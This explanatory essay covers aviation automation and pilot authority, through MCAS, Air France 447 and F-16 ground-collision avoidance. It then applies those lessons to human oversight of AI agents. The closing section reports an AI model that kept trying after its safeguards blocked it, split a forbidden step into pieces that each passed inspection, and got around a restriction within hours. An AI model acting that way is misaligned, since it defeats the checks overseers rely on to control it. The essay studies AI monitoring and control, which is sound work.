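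On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) reported that the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, whose trim inputs were shorter. The aircraft then dived into the sea about eleven minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. Neither pilot had heard of MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the manuals.

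The same aircraft had developed the same fault the evening before. A third pilot was travelling in the cockpit on that flight. After several nose-down movements, the crew cut the electrical power to the tailplane trim and flew on to Jakarta by hand. A crew could survive the fault, at least with an extra person who was free to watch.

Boeing had assessed an unwanted MCAS activation as manageable because it expected pilots to respond quickly and correctly. The NTSB (2019) found that Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS had not included the sensor failure that would cause such an activation. A false angle-of-attack reading also shook the control column and triggered warnings of unreliable speed and altitude, so the pilots had several apparent problems to sort out at once. According to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), federal guidance was based on pilots responding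 within four seconds, but in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

MCAS moved the tailplane at about 0.27 degrees per second, so it had moved it about 1.1 degrees after four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees after ten. The assumed pilot reaction time therefore determined whether Boeing's analysis considered a disturbance or something close to the worst case.

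After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded crews of the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after take-off, and the crew used the switches. But the engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was soon flying so fast that air loads made the manual trim wheel too heavy to turn. The crew restored electrical power to the trim, MCAS moved the tailplane again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's final report (2022) concentrated on MCAS, while the American and French investigators thought it said too little about how the crew had handled the thrust and speed.

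Regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months in the United States and longer elsewhere. In the revised design, MCAS compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once for each genuine rise in angle of attack, and pilots can always overcome it with the column. Pilots also train in a simulator for MCAS failure.

### Air France 447, 2009

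Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet on the night of 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the A330's airspeed probes. The measured speeds disagreed, so the computers disconnected the autopilot and autothrust and switched to alternate law, which has no hard limit to prevent a stall. The final report (BEA, 2012) describes the four minutes and 23 seconds that followed.

The computers' response was reasonable, because without a reliable airspeed they could have enforced a false limit, as Qantas 72's computers had done the previous year. The crew needed only to hold the existing attitude and thrust, which would have kept the aircraft close to its old speed. The displayed speeds were wrong for only about a minute.

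Instead, the pilot flying pulled back on the stick. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, at up to 7,000 feet per minute. An aircraft loses about 80 knots of true airspeed in climbing that far if its engines only match the drag. The stick also now moved the roll controls directly instead of commanding a rate of roll. For the first half-minute, the pilot's overcorrections rocked the aircraft from side to side and kept him busy.

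The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned a stall. The pilot kept pulling back, and the automatic trim responded by moving the tailplane almost fully nose-up. The aircraft began to fall at more than 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still above the horizon. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and had not seen how the problem began.

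The stall warning was misleading by then. The computers treated the angle of attack as invalid when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the speed rose, the reading became valid and the warning returned. Lowering the nose therefore seemed to cause a stall, and raising it seemed to end one. The crash killed all 228 people on board.

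The BEA found that the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. It also studied 13 earlier cases in which similar aircraft lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Those crews often did not follow the official procedure, but they moved the controls gently and kept the aircraft under control. Most crews could therefore survive losing the autopilot and the protections, but Flight 447's crew could not cope with the combination of surprise, darkness, false cues and a changed response to the stick. Airlines switched to a different type of probe, and regulators required more training in stalls and manual flight at altitude.

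A second crash makes it harder to treat Flight 447 as one crew's exceptional failure. In December 2014, the crew of an AirAsia A320 over the Java Sea tried to clear a recurring fault message by cutting power to the computers that triggered it. This disconnected the autopilot and put the aircraft into alternate law with the rudder slightly deflected. Indonesian investigators found that nobody touched the stick for nine seconds, while the aircraft rolled at about 6 degrees per second to a bank of 54 degrees. The pilot flying then pulled back and held the aircraft in a stall until it hit the water, killing 162 people. Both accidents happened before the ten-year period in which Airbus reports no fatal losses of control.

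### Too much authority, or none

The A330's computers accepted doubtful data too easily on the Qantas flight and rejected it on the Air France flight. Designers can't remove both risks by adjusting the threshold for rejecting data. If the computer stops flying at the first disagreement between sensors, crews will often have to take over an aircraft that could have flown itself, but if it allows more disagreement, it will sometimes act on a false reading. The 1.2-second hold that failed on Qantas 72 was meant to keep the pilots' protection in place during a momentary spike.

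Whether an automatic system should switch off or stay in control after a fault depends on how much damage a false command can do before a person can stop it, and on how well the crew can fly without the system. The 737 MAX flies acceptably without MCAS, so little is lost if MCAS switches off when its two sensors differ. A crew can also fly an A330 without its protections, but only if they recognize that the protections are gone and know what to do. The X-29 would have broken up before its pilot could react if its flight computers had switched off, so they had to stay on throughout the flight.

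More sensors or channels help with both failures, provided they fail independently and the software combines their outputs correctly. The 737 MAX had two sensors but used only one. The A330 had three, but the rule for comparing them was flawed. On Flight 447, ice blocked all the probes at about the same time, and no voting scheme could have corrected for that.

### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, had described the problem of the unprepared operator before the A320 flew. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) dealt mainly with industrial plants, where operators watched an automatic process and took over when it failed. She argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have given little thought to supporting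 them.

One of these tasks is to take over in an emergency. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may control the process like a beginner. The takeover also comes when something is already wrong, so it demands more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge observed that plant operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Flight 447's captain had less than three minutes to do this, in an aircraft that had already stalled.

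The other task is monitoring. Wartime and later research on vigilance had shown that even motivated people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. If the computer decides faster than the operator or uses information the operator can't follow, the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. The accident figures fit this, since fewer pilots ever experienced a loss of control outside a simulator as such losses became rarer.

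### How much skill do pilots lose?

Experiments support part of this account. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that those who had recently flown more by hand tended to fly better manually, particularly in holding their airspeed. This was a correlation, so pilots who fly well may also choose to hand-fly more often.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had sixteen airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator and took away its automation in stages. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control skills were rusty but mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had much more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as tracking their position without a moving map, planning the next step and recognizing a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds had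 wandered while the automation was flying did worse at these tasks.

This fits Flight 447 better than a simple loss of dexterity does. The pilot had enough handling skill to get the wings roughly level within half a minute, but he never worked out that the aircraft had stalled.

Surprise also makes pilots' responses worse. Casner and colleagues (2013) gave 18 airline pilots stalls, wind shear and engine failures in a simulator. The pilots handled these events well when they came in the form used in regular training. When the same events came unexpectedly, the pilots responded more slowly, and their responses varied widely and were often wrong. A pilot can therefore pass the same check every year by learning what to expect.

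In January 2013, the FAA advised airlines to encourage manual flying on ordinary flights. This helps pilots practise scanning and airspeed control, but it doesn't fully prepare the crew of a fly-by-wire Airbus for what happened on Flight 447. When a pilot switches off the autopilot on an ordinary flight, the aircraft stays in normal law, with automatic trim and flight limits still in place. On Flight 447, the aircraft responded differently to roll inputs and could stall. Airline crews can practise flying in those conditions only in a simulator.

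US airlines have had to include full stalls in simulator training since 2019. Making the exercises less predictable may matter as much as adding them. Landman and colleagues (2018) trained two groups of ten pilots to handle control problems, one with fixed exercises and the other with varied, unannounced ones. The pilots with the varied training applied what they had learned more effectively in a surprise test.

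## Who has final authority in the cockpit?

Final authority in the cockpit consists of four powers, and Airbus and Boeing differ on only two of them. The common summary, that the computer has final authority on an Airbus and the pilot has it on a Boeing, treats the four as one.

| Power | Airbus, with everything working | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | The pilot | The pilot |
| Setting the limits | The designers, within the regulator's rules | The designers, within the regulator's rules |
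| Overriding a limit in flight | Nobody | The pilot, by using more force |
| Switching the protection off | The pilot, but only by a workaround | The pilot, with a guarded switch |

On both aircraft the pilot decides whether to land, divert or climb away. The designers set most of the limits years before the flight, but airlines can set some. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a report for the Air Line Pilots Association, the main US pilots' union, describes an airline that capped the engines of its A319s at 22,000 pounds of thrust each. The aircraft's certificate allowed 23,500 pounds, and the engines could produce 30,000. Such caps reduce fuel use and engine wear, but the pilot can't lift them in an emergency. When United Airlines pilots flew a simulated A320 through wind shear after take-off, raising the thrust by roughly a tenth cut the average height loss from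 495 feet to 395. On the McDonnell Douglas MD-90, pilots can exceed the normal thrust setting and get the engines' full rated thrust by pushing the throttles through a stop.

A 777 pilot can override a limit by pulling harder, without diagnosing anything first, but must have concluded that the computers are at fault before using the switch that turns off the protection. An Airbus pilot has only the workaround mentioned earlier, turning off two air-data units, and Rogers found no approved or obvious way to override the protections. The Airbus computers can themselves drop the protections after a failure, as they did on Air France 447, so the designers also decided in advance when the pilot would get unrestricted control.

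### The pilot-in-command rule

Under US law (14 CFR 91.3), the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to ..." In an emergency, the pilot may break the operating rules as far as the emergency requires. This authority settles disputes between people, so a captain can refuse a controller's instruction or an airline's request to continue a flight, but it doesn't require manufacturers to build aircraft that carry out every command.

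In his book *Aviation Automation*, which Rogers quotes, the former NASA scientist Charles Billings asked whether a pilot whose control is limited by software still has "full authority to do whatever is necessary to avoid an imminent collision".

The answer depends on whether authority includes the ability to carry out a decision as well as the right to make it. Aviation rules give the pilot that right, but the control law determines whether the aircraft will do what the pilot has decided. At a hard limit, an Airbus captain may decide to go further but cannot make the aircraft do so, and is still responsible for the outcome.

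No pilot has unlimited control over an aircraft, however. Rogers accepts that mechanical stops and hydraulic power restrict the controls even on a conventional airliner. He is less consistent about how much authority the pilot should have. Early in the report he writes that this authority need not include the ability to endanger the aircraft's structure, but later he argues that a pilot about to hit the ground must be free to overstress it. Only the second position clearly conflicts with Airbus's load-factor limit.

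### The case for hard limits

People with flying experience helped design the hard limits. Bernard Ziegler, the most influential figure in Airbus's fly-by-wire design, was a former fighter pilot who flew the A320 on its first flight.

Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, interviewed John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington. Lauber said the design was meant to keep aircraft out of situations in which the pilot would need more than 2.5 g. Airbus had asked what fly-by-wire could do about the two biggest causes of fatal accidents: loss of control and controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground.

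The advantage is clearest when an aircraft must climb to avoid terrain. After a ground-proximity warning, the crew of a conventional airliner applies full thrust and raises the nose at about 3 degrees per second, to between 15 and 20 degrees. If the stick shaker starts, the pilot has to hold the nose at the angle where the shaker just begins to activate, which gives nearly the best climb available. This is hard because speed, thrust and stick forces are all changing.

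In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, during such an attempt. Rogers cites the accident report's estimate that the aircraft could have been 300 feet above the point of impact if the pilot had held the stick-shaker angle perfectly. The crew had also left the speed brakes extended. On an Airbus, when the pilot pulls the stick fully back and selects full thrust, the control law holds the aircraft at its limit and the speed brakes retract automatically. Although Rogers wanted an override, he names Cali as an accident that a fly-by-wire design might have changed.

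Lauber also argued that few airline pilots know how 2.5 g feels, let alone how to judge a higher load, because they may rarely exceed 1.25 g in an entire career. "You don't need engineering test pilot skills to fly this airplane," he said. He compared the limits to anti-skid brakes, which take over from the driver or pilot and stop the vehicle better than they could. Rogers replied that a pilot can switch the anti-skid off.

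### The case for soft limits

Rogers's main argument is that if the pilot can't override a limit, the designer must have anticipated every situation in which it will apply, and any oversight replaces a pilot's error with a designer's. His example is an Airbus A300 that temporarily lost all its cockpit displays during an upset. A monitoring function reset them when the measured roll rate exceeded 40 degrees per second, because the designers had assumed that no A300 would roll that fast. The A300 has conventional controls and the threshold was not a flight limit, but a flight limit can rest on the same kind of assumption.

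Sensors can also fail together. Boeing's director of flight test, John Cashman, told Rogers about lightning strikes that had welded both of an aircraft's angle-of-attack vanes in place. If the vanes stick at a high reading, a hard limit might prevent the pilot from slowing down enough to land. Rogers writes that a warning system the pilot can't override "is now in command of the aircraft". Qantas 72 later confirmed the danger of false data. MCAS, on a Boeing with mechanical controls, showed that pilots can't always overcome an automatic command, even when the manufacturer generally favors pilot authority.

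The third argument is that the aircraft can often do more than the limit allows. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747SP fell from about 40,000 feet to 9,000 over the Pacific. The crew pulled about 5 g in the recovery and tore away parts of the tail, but landed safely in San Francisco. Lauber answered that an Airbus would not have got into the dive, because its low-speed protection would have disconnected the autopilot's altitude hold and let the aircraft descend to keep its speed. The incident shows that an airframe can survive well beyond 2.5 g, but it is weaker evidence that a protected aircraft would ever need to exceed that load.

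How much the extra load factor would help can be estimated. If an aircraft dives at an angle γ and pulls out at a constant speed V and load factor n, it loses a height of

h = (V²/g) · ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

Pulling out of a 30-degree dive at 400 knots takes about 1,210 feet of altitude at 2.5 g, 920 feet at 3 g and 740 feet at 3.5 g, if the aircraft reaches the load factor at once. Pulling 3 g instead of 2.5 g would save nearly 300 feet, enough to change the outcome of some accidents.

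Regulations require the structure to withstand 50 percent more than the 2.5 g limit, or 3.75 g, before it fails. Rogers points out that designers set the limit for the aircraft's maximum weight, and that a lighter aircraft puts less load on its wings at the same g. For an A320 that weighs 169,750 pounds at take-off and 130,000 pounds on descent, he calculates that 4.9 g on descent would produce the same total load as 3.75 g at take-off. He concedes that no engineering analysis supports flying at 4.9 g. That figure uses up the whole safety margin, and keeping the margin would reduce it to 3.3 g. The calculation also doesn't cover parts such as the engine mountings, whose load doesn't fall as the aircraft burns fuel.

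Rogers therefore proposed a hard limit with an override. One press of a button on the sidestick would raise the load-factor limit from 2.5 to 3 g, and a second press would raise it to 3.5. Lauber objected that another half g could take a pilot "from an incipient stall right into a stall". That would be a danger if the button also removed the angle-of-attack limit, but a designer could leave that limit in place. His second objection is harder to answer, because pilots would need training in when to press the button and nobody had data on which to base it.

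The shape of the controls may also have influenced Airbus's choice. Rogers mentions unpublished research by Boeing and Calspan suggesting that rising force is a poor way to signal a limit on a stick that moves only a short distance. If so, Airbus may have had few alternatives once it adopted a small sidestick, although the powered sidesticks described earlier have since made it an open question again whether force can work as a signal on such a stick.

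### The 1999 flight tests

The union also tested both designs in flight. Rogers and three colleagues flew a Boeing 777-300 from Seattle, and he and two of them later flew an Airbus A330-200 from Toulouse. At a safe height, they descended at 1,500 feet per minute and pulled up as if they had received a terrain warning. They compared a smooth pull, meant to be about 3 degrees per second, with an aggressive one. In the Airbus, the aggressive pull was full back stick.

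| Aircraft and speed | Pitch rate | Load factor | Time below starting height | Height lost | Lead over the smooth pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A330, landing configuration, 145 knots | 3.2°/s | 1.38 g | 7.8 s | 82 ft | |
| A330, same, full back stick | 6.0°/s | 1.44 g | 5.3 s | 52 ft | 115 ft |
| A330, flaps and gear up, 250 knots | 3.2°/s | 1.76 g | 5.7 s | 68 ft | |
| A330, same, full back stick | 5.5°/s | 1.83 g | 3.4 s | 40 ft | 172 ft |
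| 777, landing configuration, 150 knots | 4.0°/s | 1.6 g | 5.7 s | 50 ft | |
| 777, same, aggressive pull | 7.6°/s | 1.7 g | 4.8 s | 67 ft | 50 ft |
| 777, flaps and gear up, 300 knots | 3.5°/s | 1.8 g | 4.7 s | 80 ft | |
| 777, same, aggressive pull | 6.0°/s | 2.25 g | 3.1 s | 60 ft | 140 ft |

The last column gives the height of the aggressively flown aircraft when the other one would have regained its starting height. Some of the figures are uncertain because the report gives different values elsewhere: 75 and 35 feet for the A330's height losses in the landing configuration, and 180 feet, in a chart, for the last 777 lead.

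Full back stick helped the A330 in both configurations. An aggressive pull also helped the 777 with its flaps and gear up. In the landing configuration, it at first left the 777 17 feet lower, although the simulator had predicted an improvement. In that run the pilot raised the nose to 30 degrees and set off the stick shaker. The aircraft gained 900 feet and then stopped climbing, at 105 knots with full thrust. A soft limit let the pilot pull hard enough to use up the speed needed to keep climbing.

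Rogers concluded that soft limits gave no distinct advantage in open-loop performance, where the pilot makes an input and doesn't adjust it. When the pilots steered towards a target, they reached it more quickly and consistently in the Airbus. Yet the team preferred Boeing's soft limits. The report calls this "a subjective judgement", based on the premise that a pilot might need the aircraft's full capability in a situation the designers had not foreseen.

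The tests couldn't have settled whether exceeding the 2.5 g limit is valuable, because no recorded run reached it. They are a better guide to how easily a pilot can use the performance inside the limits, and the Airbus did well in that respect. Even this comparison is rough, because the two aircraft flew at different weights and, in the runs with flaps and gear up, at different speeds. All three A330 evaluators also held A320 ratings, while none had a rating on the 777.

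The tests also led United Airlines to change its procedure. Until then, no US airline had followed Airbus's advice to pull the stick fully back, because none thought it prudent. Their crews flew the gentler manoeuvre developed for conventional aircraft, losing much of the benefit of the hard limit. The evaluators found a pitch rate of 3 degrees per second hard to fly accurately, since neither cockpit displayed pitch rate.

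Rogers recommended that future aircraft combine the two designs. Pilots would get the maximum permitted performance as easily as in an Airbus, and could then override the limit if they needed more.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Airbus and Boeing disagree about how to handle a pilot who asks for more than the aircraft can safely do, but many fighter pilots have died because they did nothing, often after becoming disoriented or losing consciousness in a hard turn. Air Force Magazine reports that flying into the ground accounted for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. Engineers tried six warning systems, with no effect on the accident rate. Unconscious pilots couldn't respond, and conscious pilots ignored the warnings or switched them off because they came too early and were annoying.

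The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service since 2014, takes control when a crash is imminent, then returns it to the pilot. It uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on a stored terrain map, and continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. When that path is about to touch the terrain, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g. Guardrails, the system tested on the X-62, makes a similar prediction but blends the pilot's commands with the recovery. Singletary and colleagues consider it disruptive to switch completely to a backup manoeuvre.

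The designers based the timing on flight tests in which pilots flew at the ground from many dive and bank angles. The pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from the ground, so the system acts when the pilot has between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time left. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then. Acting this late also keeps low flying possible, because an F-16 in a 30-degree dive at 450 knots loses about 380 feet every second.

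The design follows three rules, in order of priority: "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions" (Shapiro, *Point of Recovery*). The first means that the system must never make the aircraft depart from controlled flight or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot. The second requires it to leave the pilot free for low-level missions, combat manoeuvres and close formation. Preventing collisions comes last because a system that annoys pilots gets switched off and then can't protect them. According to the FAA VAIL project's *GCAS Introduction*, the system does nothing unless its action is sure to help.

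The pilot can override the automatic recovery system by disabling it or pulling harder than 5 g. Before the system acts, chevrons converge on the head-up display and a warning sounds. The first pilot it saved pulled 7 g and recovered at a higher altitude than the system would have alone. In another case that Shapiro describes, a student lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor repeatedly called for him to recover. The system rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up.

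Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves involving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The company still gives a figure of at least 13 pilots in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. These are the manufacturer's figures, and nobody can prove that each pilot would otherwise have died. But when a pilot has less than a second left and hasn't responded, the case that the system saved a life is stronger than it is for most safety equipment. The F-35 already has the system, and the Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers are next, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

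The Air Force could have had the system much sooner. Shapiro writes that it was fully functional in the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had not divided the accidents by hours flown. When he did this, he saw that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or could not react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure.

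The F-16 pilot keeps three of the four powers: choosing the goal, overriding the system and switching it off. The designers hold the fourth, setting the point at which the system acts. The computer gains only the authority to act briefly when the pilot has not. This arrangement can coexist with hard limits, since the F-16 still has its angle-of-attack limiter.

### Would it work on airliners?

In 1999 Airbus was considering an automatic recovery from terrain warnings for the A3XX, the large airliner that became the A380. The argument for it was that a delay by the crew would endanger too many people. Rogers called it "unconscionable" to let a system take control on a possibly false warning without giving the pilot an override. He had seen ground-proximity warnings go off at high altitude in holding patterns, where aircraft circle at different heights while waiting to land. The radar altimeter,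 which measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground, can pick up another aircraft below instead. An automatic climb could then take the aircraft into traffic above it. Rogers also worried that a startled crew might mistake a sudden climb for a malfunction.

The F-16's system meets part of this objection, because the pilot can override it and it compares the aircraft's position with a terrain map. It also acts much later than a system triggered by an airliner's terrain warning would. That warning can come from 5 to 60 seconds before impact, and at 60 seconds the crew still has plenty of time to act.

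*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) proposes a way to certify such a system for light aircraft, with airliners to follow later. The FAA sponsored the report but has not made it policy. Under the proposal, the system must follow the F-16's three rules, alert the pilot before it acts, and let the pilot disconnect it and take manual control immediately. It would work through an ordinary autopilot, which moves the controls only at normal rates, so a single fault in the collision-avoidance software could not drive a control surface to the end of its travel.

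An override does not solve the problem of false alarms, which are more likely in aircraft that maneuver gently. Only the part of the load factor above 1 g slows a descent, so a 2 g pull-up needs about four times as much height as a 5 g one from the same moderate rate of descent. Certified autopilots generally stay below 2 g, so the system has to act further from the ground, where a pilot may be flying normally.

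*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) reports that NASA's collision avoidance software for light aircraft prevented 98.5 percent of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated conditions. But when the researchers applied it to recorded tracks from more than 8,000 real flights, it would have taken control unnecessarily on over 30 percent of them, especially near airports, where pilots fly towards the ground on purpose.

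LeClair and colleagues had reported few unnecessary activations when they flew a version of the same software for 61 hours. Hook's recordings cover more than 3,000 hours of everyday flying, so they are probably the better guide to ordinary use. But the team had to reconstruct each flight from broadcast positions, and errors in the recorded heights caused some of the false activations.

NLR, the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, reports that engineers see no reason why airliners couldn't have similar technology, but that pilots insist on keeping final authority. Accident figures also support the pilots' position. In Airbus's statistics, even jets without envelope protection had only about one fatal flight into terrain per 100 million flights. If an automatic system on those jets pulled up unnecessarily once in 100,000 flights, it would do so about 1,000 times for every fatal accident it could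 prevent. It would save lives overall only if those pull-ups were almost always harmless, which they might not be in a crowded holding pattern.

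## What would keep AI-run processes within human steering bandwidth?

Engineers could let an F-16's computer take control in the last second before impact because they knew how fast the ground was approaching and which manoeuvre would avoid it. People who supervise AI systems are also short of time, but they know much less about how soon a failure will come or which action would prevent it. Human steering bandwidth is the rate at which they can notice a change, decide, and make a correction that takes effect. A process can safely run faster than that, as unstable aircraft do on every flight, if it has the features that make those aircraft flyable.

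The flight case suggests six requirements.

| Requirement | In an aircraft | In an AI-run process |
|---|---|---|
| Know how fast errors grow, compared with the time people need to correct them | Time to double against the pilot's delay | How far a mistake spreads between reviews |
| Have a trusted inner loop faster than the process | Feedback from motion sensors to the control surfaces | Automatic checks on what the AI does |
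| Let people command outcomes they can judge | A stick that commands the flight path | Requests whose results people can check |
| Cap the rate of change | Limits on what the pilot can command | Limits on how much can change in an hour or a day |
| Keep a reserve for correction | Unused elevator travel | Free reviewer time and a way to undo changes |
| Fail into a state people can handle | A backup control law the pilot has practised | A pause that leaves work people understand |

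This list is an inference from the flight tests and accidents, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it. Some researchers have drawn parts of the comparison between aviation and AI. Singletary and colleagues designed their Guardrails system to supervise both AI and human pilots, and present it as a general method for autonomous systems. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) start from Bainbridge's argument about automation and cite the FAA's pilot certification standards as one model for testing whether AI developers' staff understand their own work.

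### An error that doubles every two hours

Suppose AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, maintain a company's software. One agent writes a faulty piece of code. Other agents copy it or build on it, and the number of affected places doubles every two hours. Engineers review the system every eight hours. A fault that appears in one place just after a review will have spread to 16 places by the next, and to 32 if the engineers then need two hours to agree on a repair and install it.

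In this model, reviewing more often can have the same effect as slowing the agents. Reviewing every four hours would cut the growth in faults between reviews from a factor of 16 to a factor of 4, and so would slowing the agents until faults doubled every four hours.

Missed faults do more damage than you would expect from the miss rate. The next table gives the average number of places a fault has affected by the time a review catches it, assuming each review is equally likely to miss it.

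| Chance that a review misses the fault | Reviews every 8 hours | Reviews every 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 2.0 |
| 3% | 30 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 76 | 2.1 |
| 10% | No finite average | 2.3 |

Each time a review misses a fault, the damage grows another 16-fold. Once reviews miss more than one fault in sixteen, the few faults that slip through several reviews in a row do more damage than all the others combined, though a real fault would eventually run out of code to spread to. With reviews every two hours, the same engineers could miss one fault in ten with little added damage.

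The two-hour figure is invented. Many software faults don't spread, and for those a wait of eight hours may do little harm. A company trying to meet the first requirement would have to find out when past faults appeared, measure how fast each one spread, and compare that with how long people took to find and fix it.

### Review is already falling behind

We have good evidence from one company on how much of this work people still check. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it.

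The company reached the goal in ten months. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

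The total number of changes tripled and the share without any human review rose from 11 to 32 percent, so the number that no other person looked at rose about ninefold.

The software did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or most faults in this company's code may never have been the kind that spread.

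Open-source projects show the same tendency. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 percent of merged changes that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little stake in a project got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than its core members did.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August. Checking each one for ten seconds would have required about 16,500 full-time staff.

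### An inner loop that people can trust

Anthropic has machines do the fast checking. An automatic monitor examines every action before it runs, usually within seconds. In August it blocked roughly 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system checks the agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

This is an inner loop with an outer loop around it, and fifty cases a week is slow enough for people to think about each one. But they see only one in 2,000 of the flagged records, so their judgement counts only if the automatic ranking selects the right fifty. Mint reports how often the monitor acts, but trust depends more on how often it misses something, which a count of blocked actions doesn't measure.

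Checking actions one at a time has the same weakness as MCAS, which limited each movement but not the total. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that kept trying after its safeguards blocked it. In one case, it split a forbidden step into pieces that each passed inspection. In another, it found a way around a restriction in about an hour, well within an eight-hour review cycle.

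OpenAI paused the model's internal use and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. In replays of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The test used a small set of situations, and the model did not always repeat its earlier actions. OpenAI restored limited access and has since tuned the system to interrupt less often, the same compromise that the designers of Auto GCAS had to make for fighter pilots.

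Aviation researchers have asked how to fly an AI controller that nobody can fully verify. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that ordinary testing of an autonomous controller could take hundreds of billions of hours. The alternative it presents is run-time assurance, a separate layer that monitors the aircraft and changes any command that would break a safety limit. The paper analyses a proposed test in which a neural network would steer an uncrewed-style wingman into formation with a piloted aircraft, while the run-time assurance layer prevented collisions and kept the wingman inside a boundary.

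The layer is independent of the network and works without information about the network's objective. It needs only the positions and speeds of two aircraft and a rule about how close they may come. Guardrails likewise needs only a model of the aircraft, a numerical limit and a backup manoeuvre.

Some limits on software agents fit this pattern. A program can enforce a ceiling on payments or cut off access to outside networks, and stopping the agent often serves as the backup. No one has a comparable formula for judging whether a research result is honest or whether code does what its user wanted. To enforce limits like these, the inner loop has to interpret the work, which so far means using another AI.

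### Commands that people can judge

With the Navy's carrier-landing software, the pilot commands a flight path and can see at once whether the aircraft is on it. AI companies are moving towards broad commands too. Anthropic rates its AI model, Claude, as leading 26 percent of the company's research and development, where "leading" means completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise in this sense without understanding the work. Someone who asks for a faster program can time the result without knowing whether it is still secure.

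The company that He and colleagues studied shows what a command can leave out. Its technology officer asked for twice as many merged changes per engineer, and the count confirmed that engineers had delivered them, but it did not measure human review, which had thinned. Pilots have the same difficulty under a load-factor law, which holds the flight path they asked for while the speed falls.

People can also keep the decisions they are good at and leave the rest to machines. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes search drones that use a language model to interpret what they find. A drone can ignore a clue, change its own plan, ask the swarm for help or refer the decision to a human operator. The operator might have to approve a flight into prohibited airspace but doesn't steer each drone.

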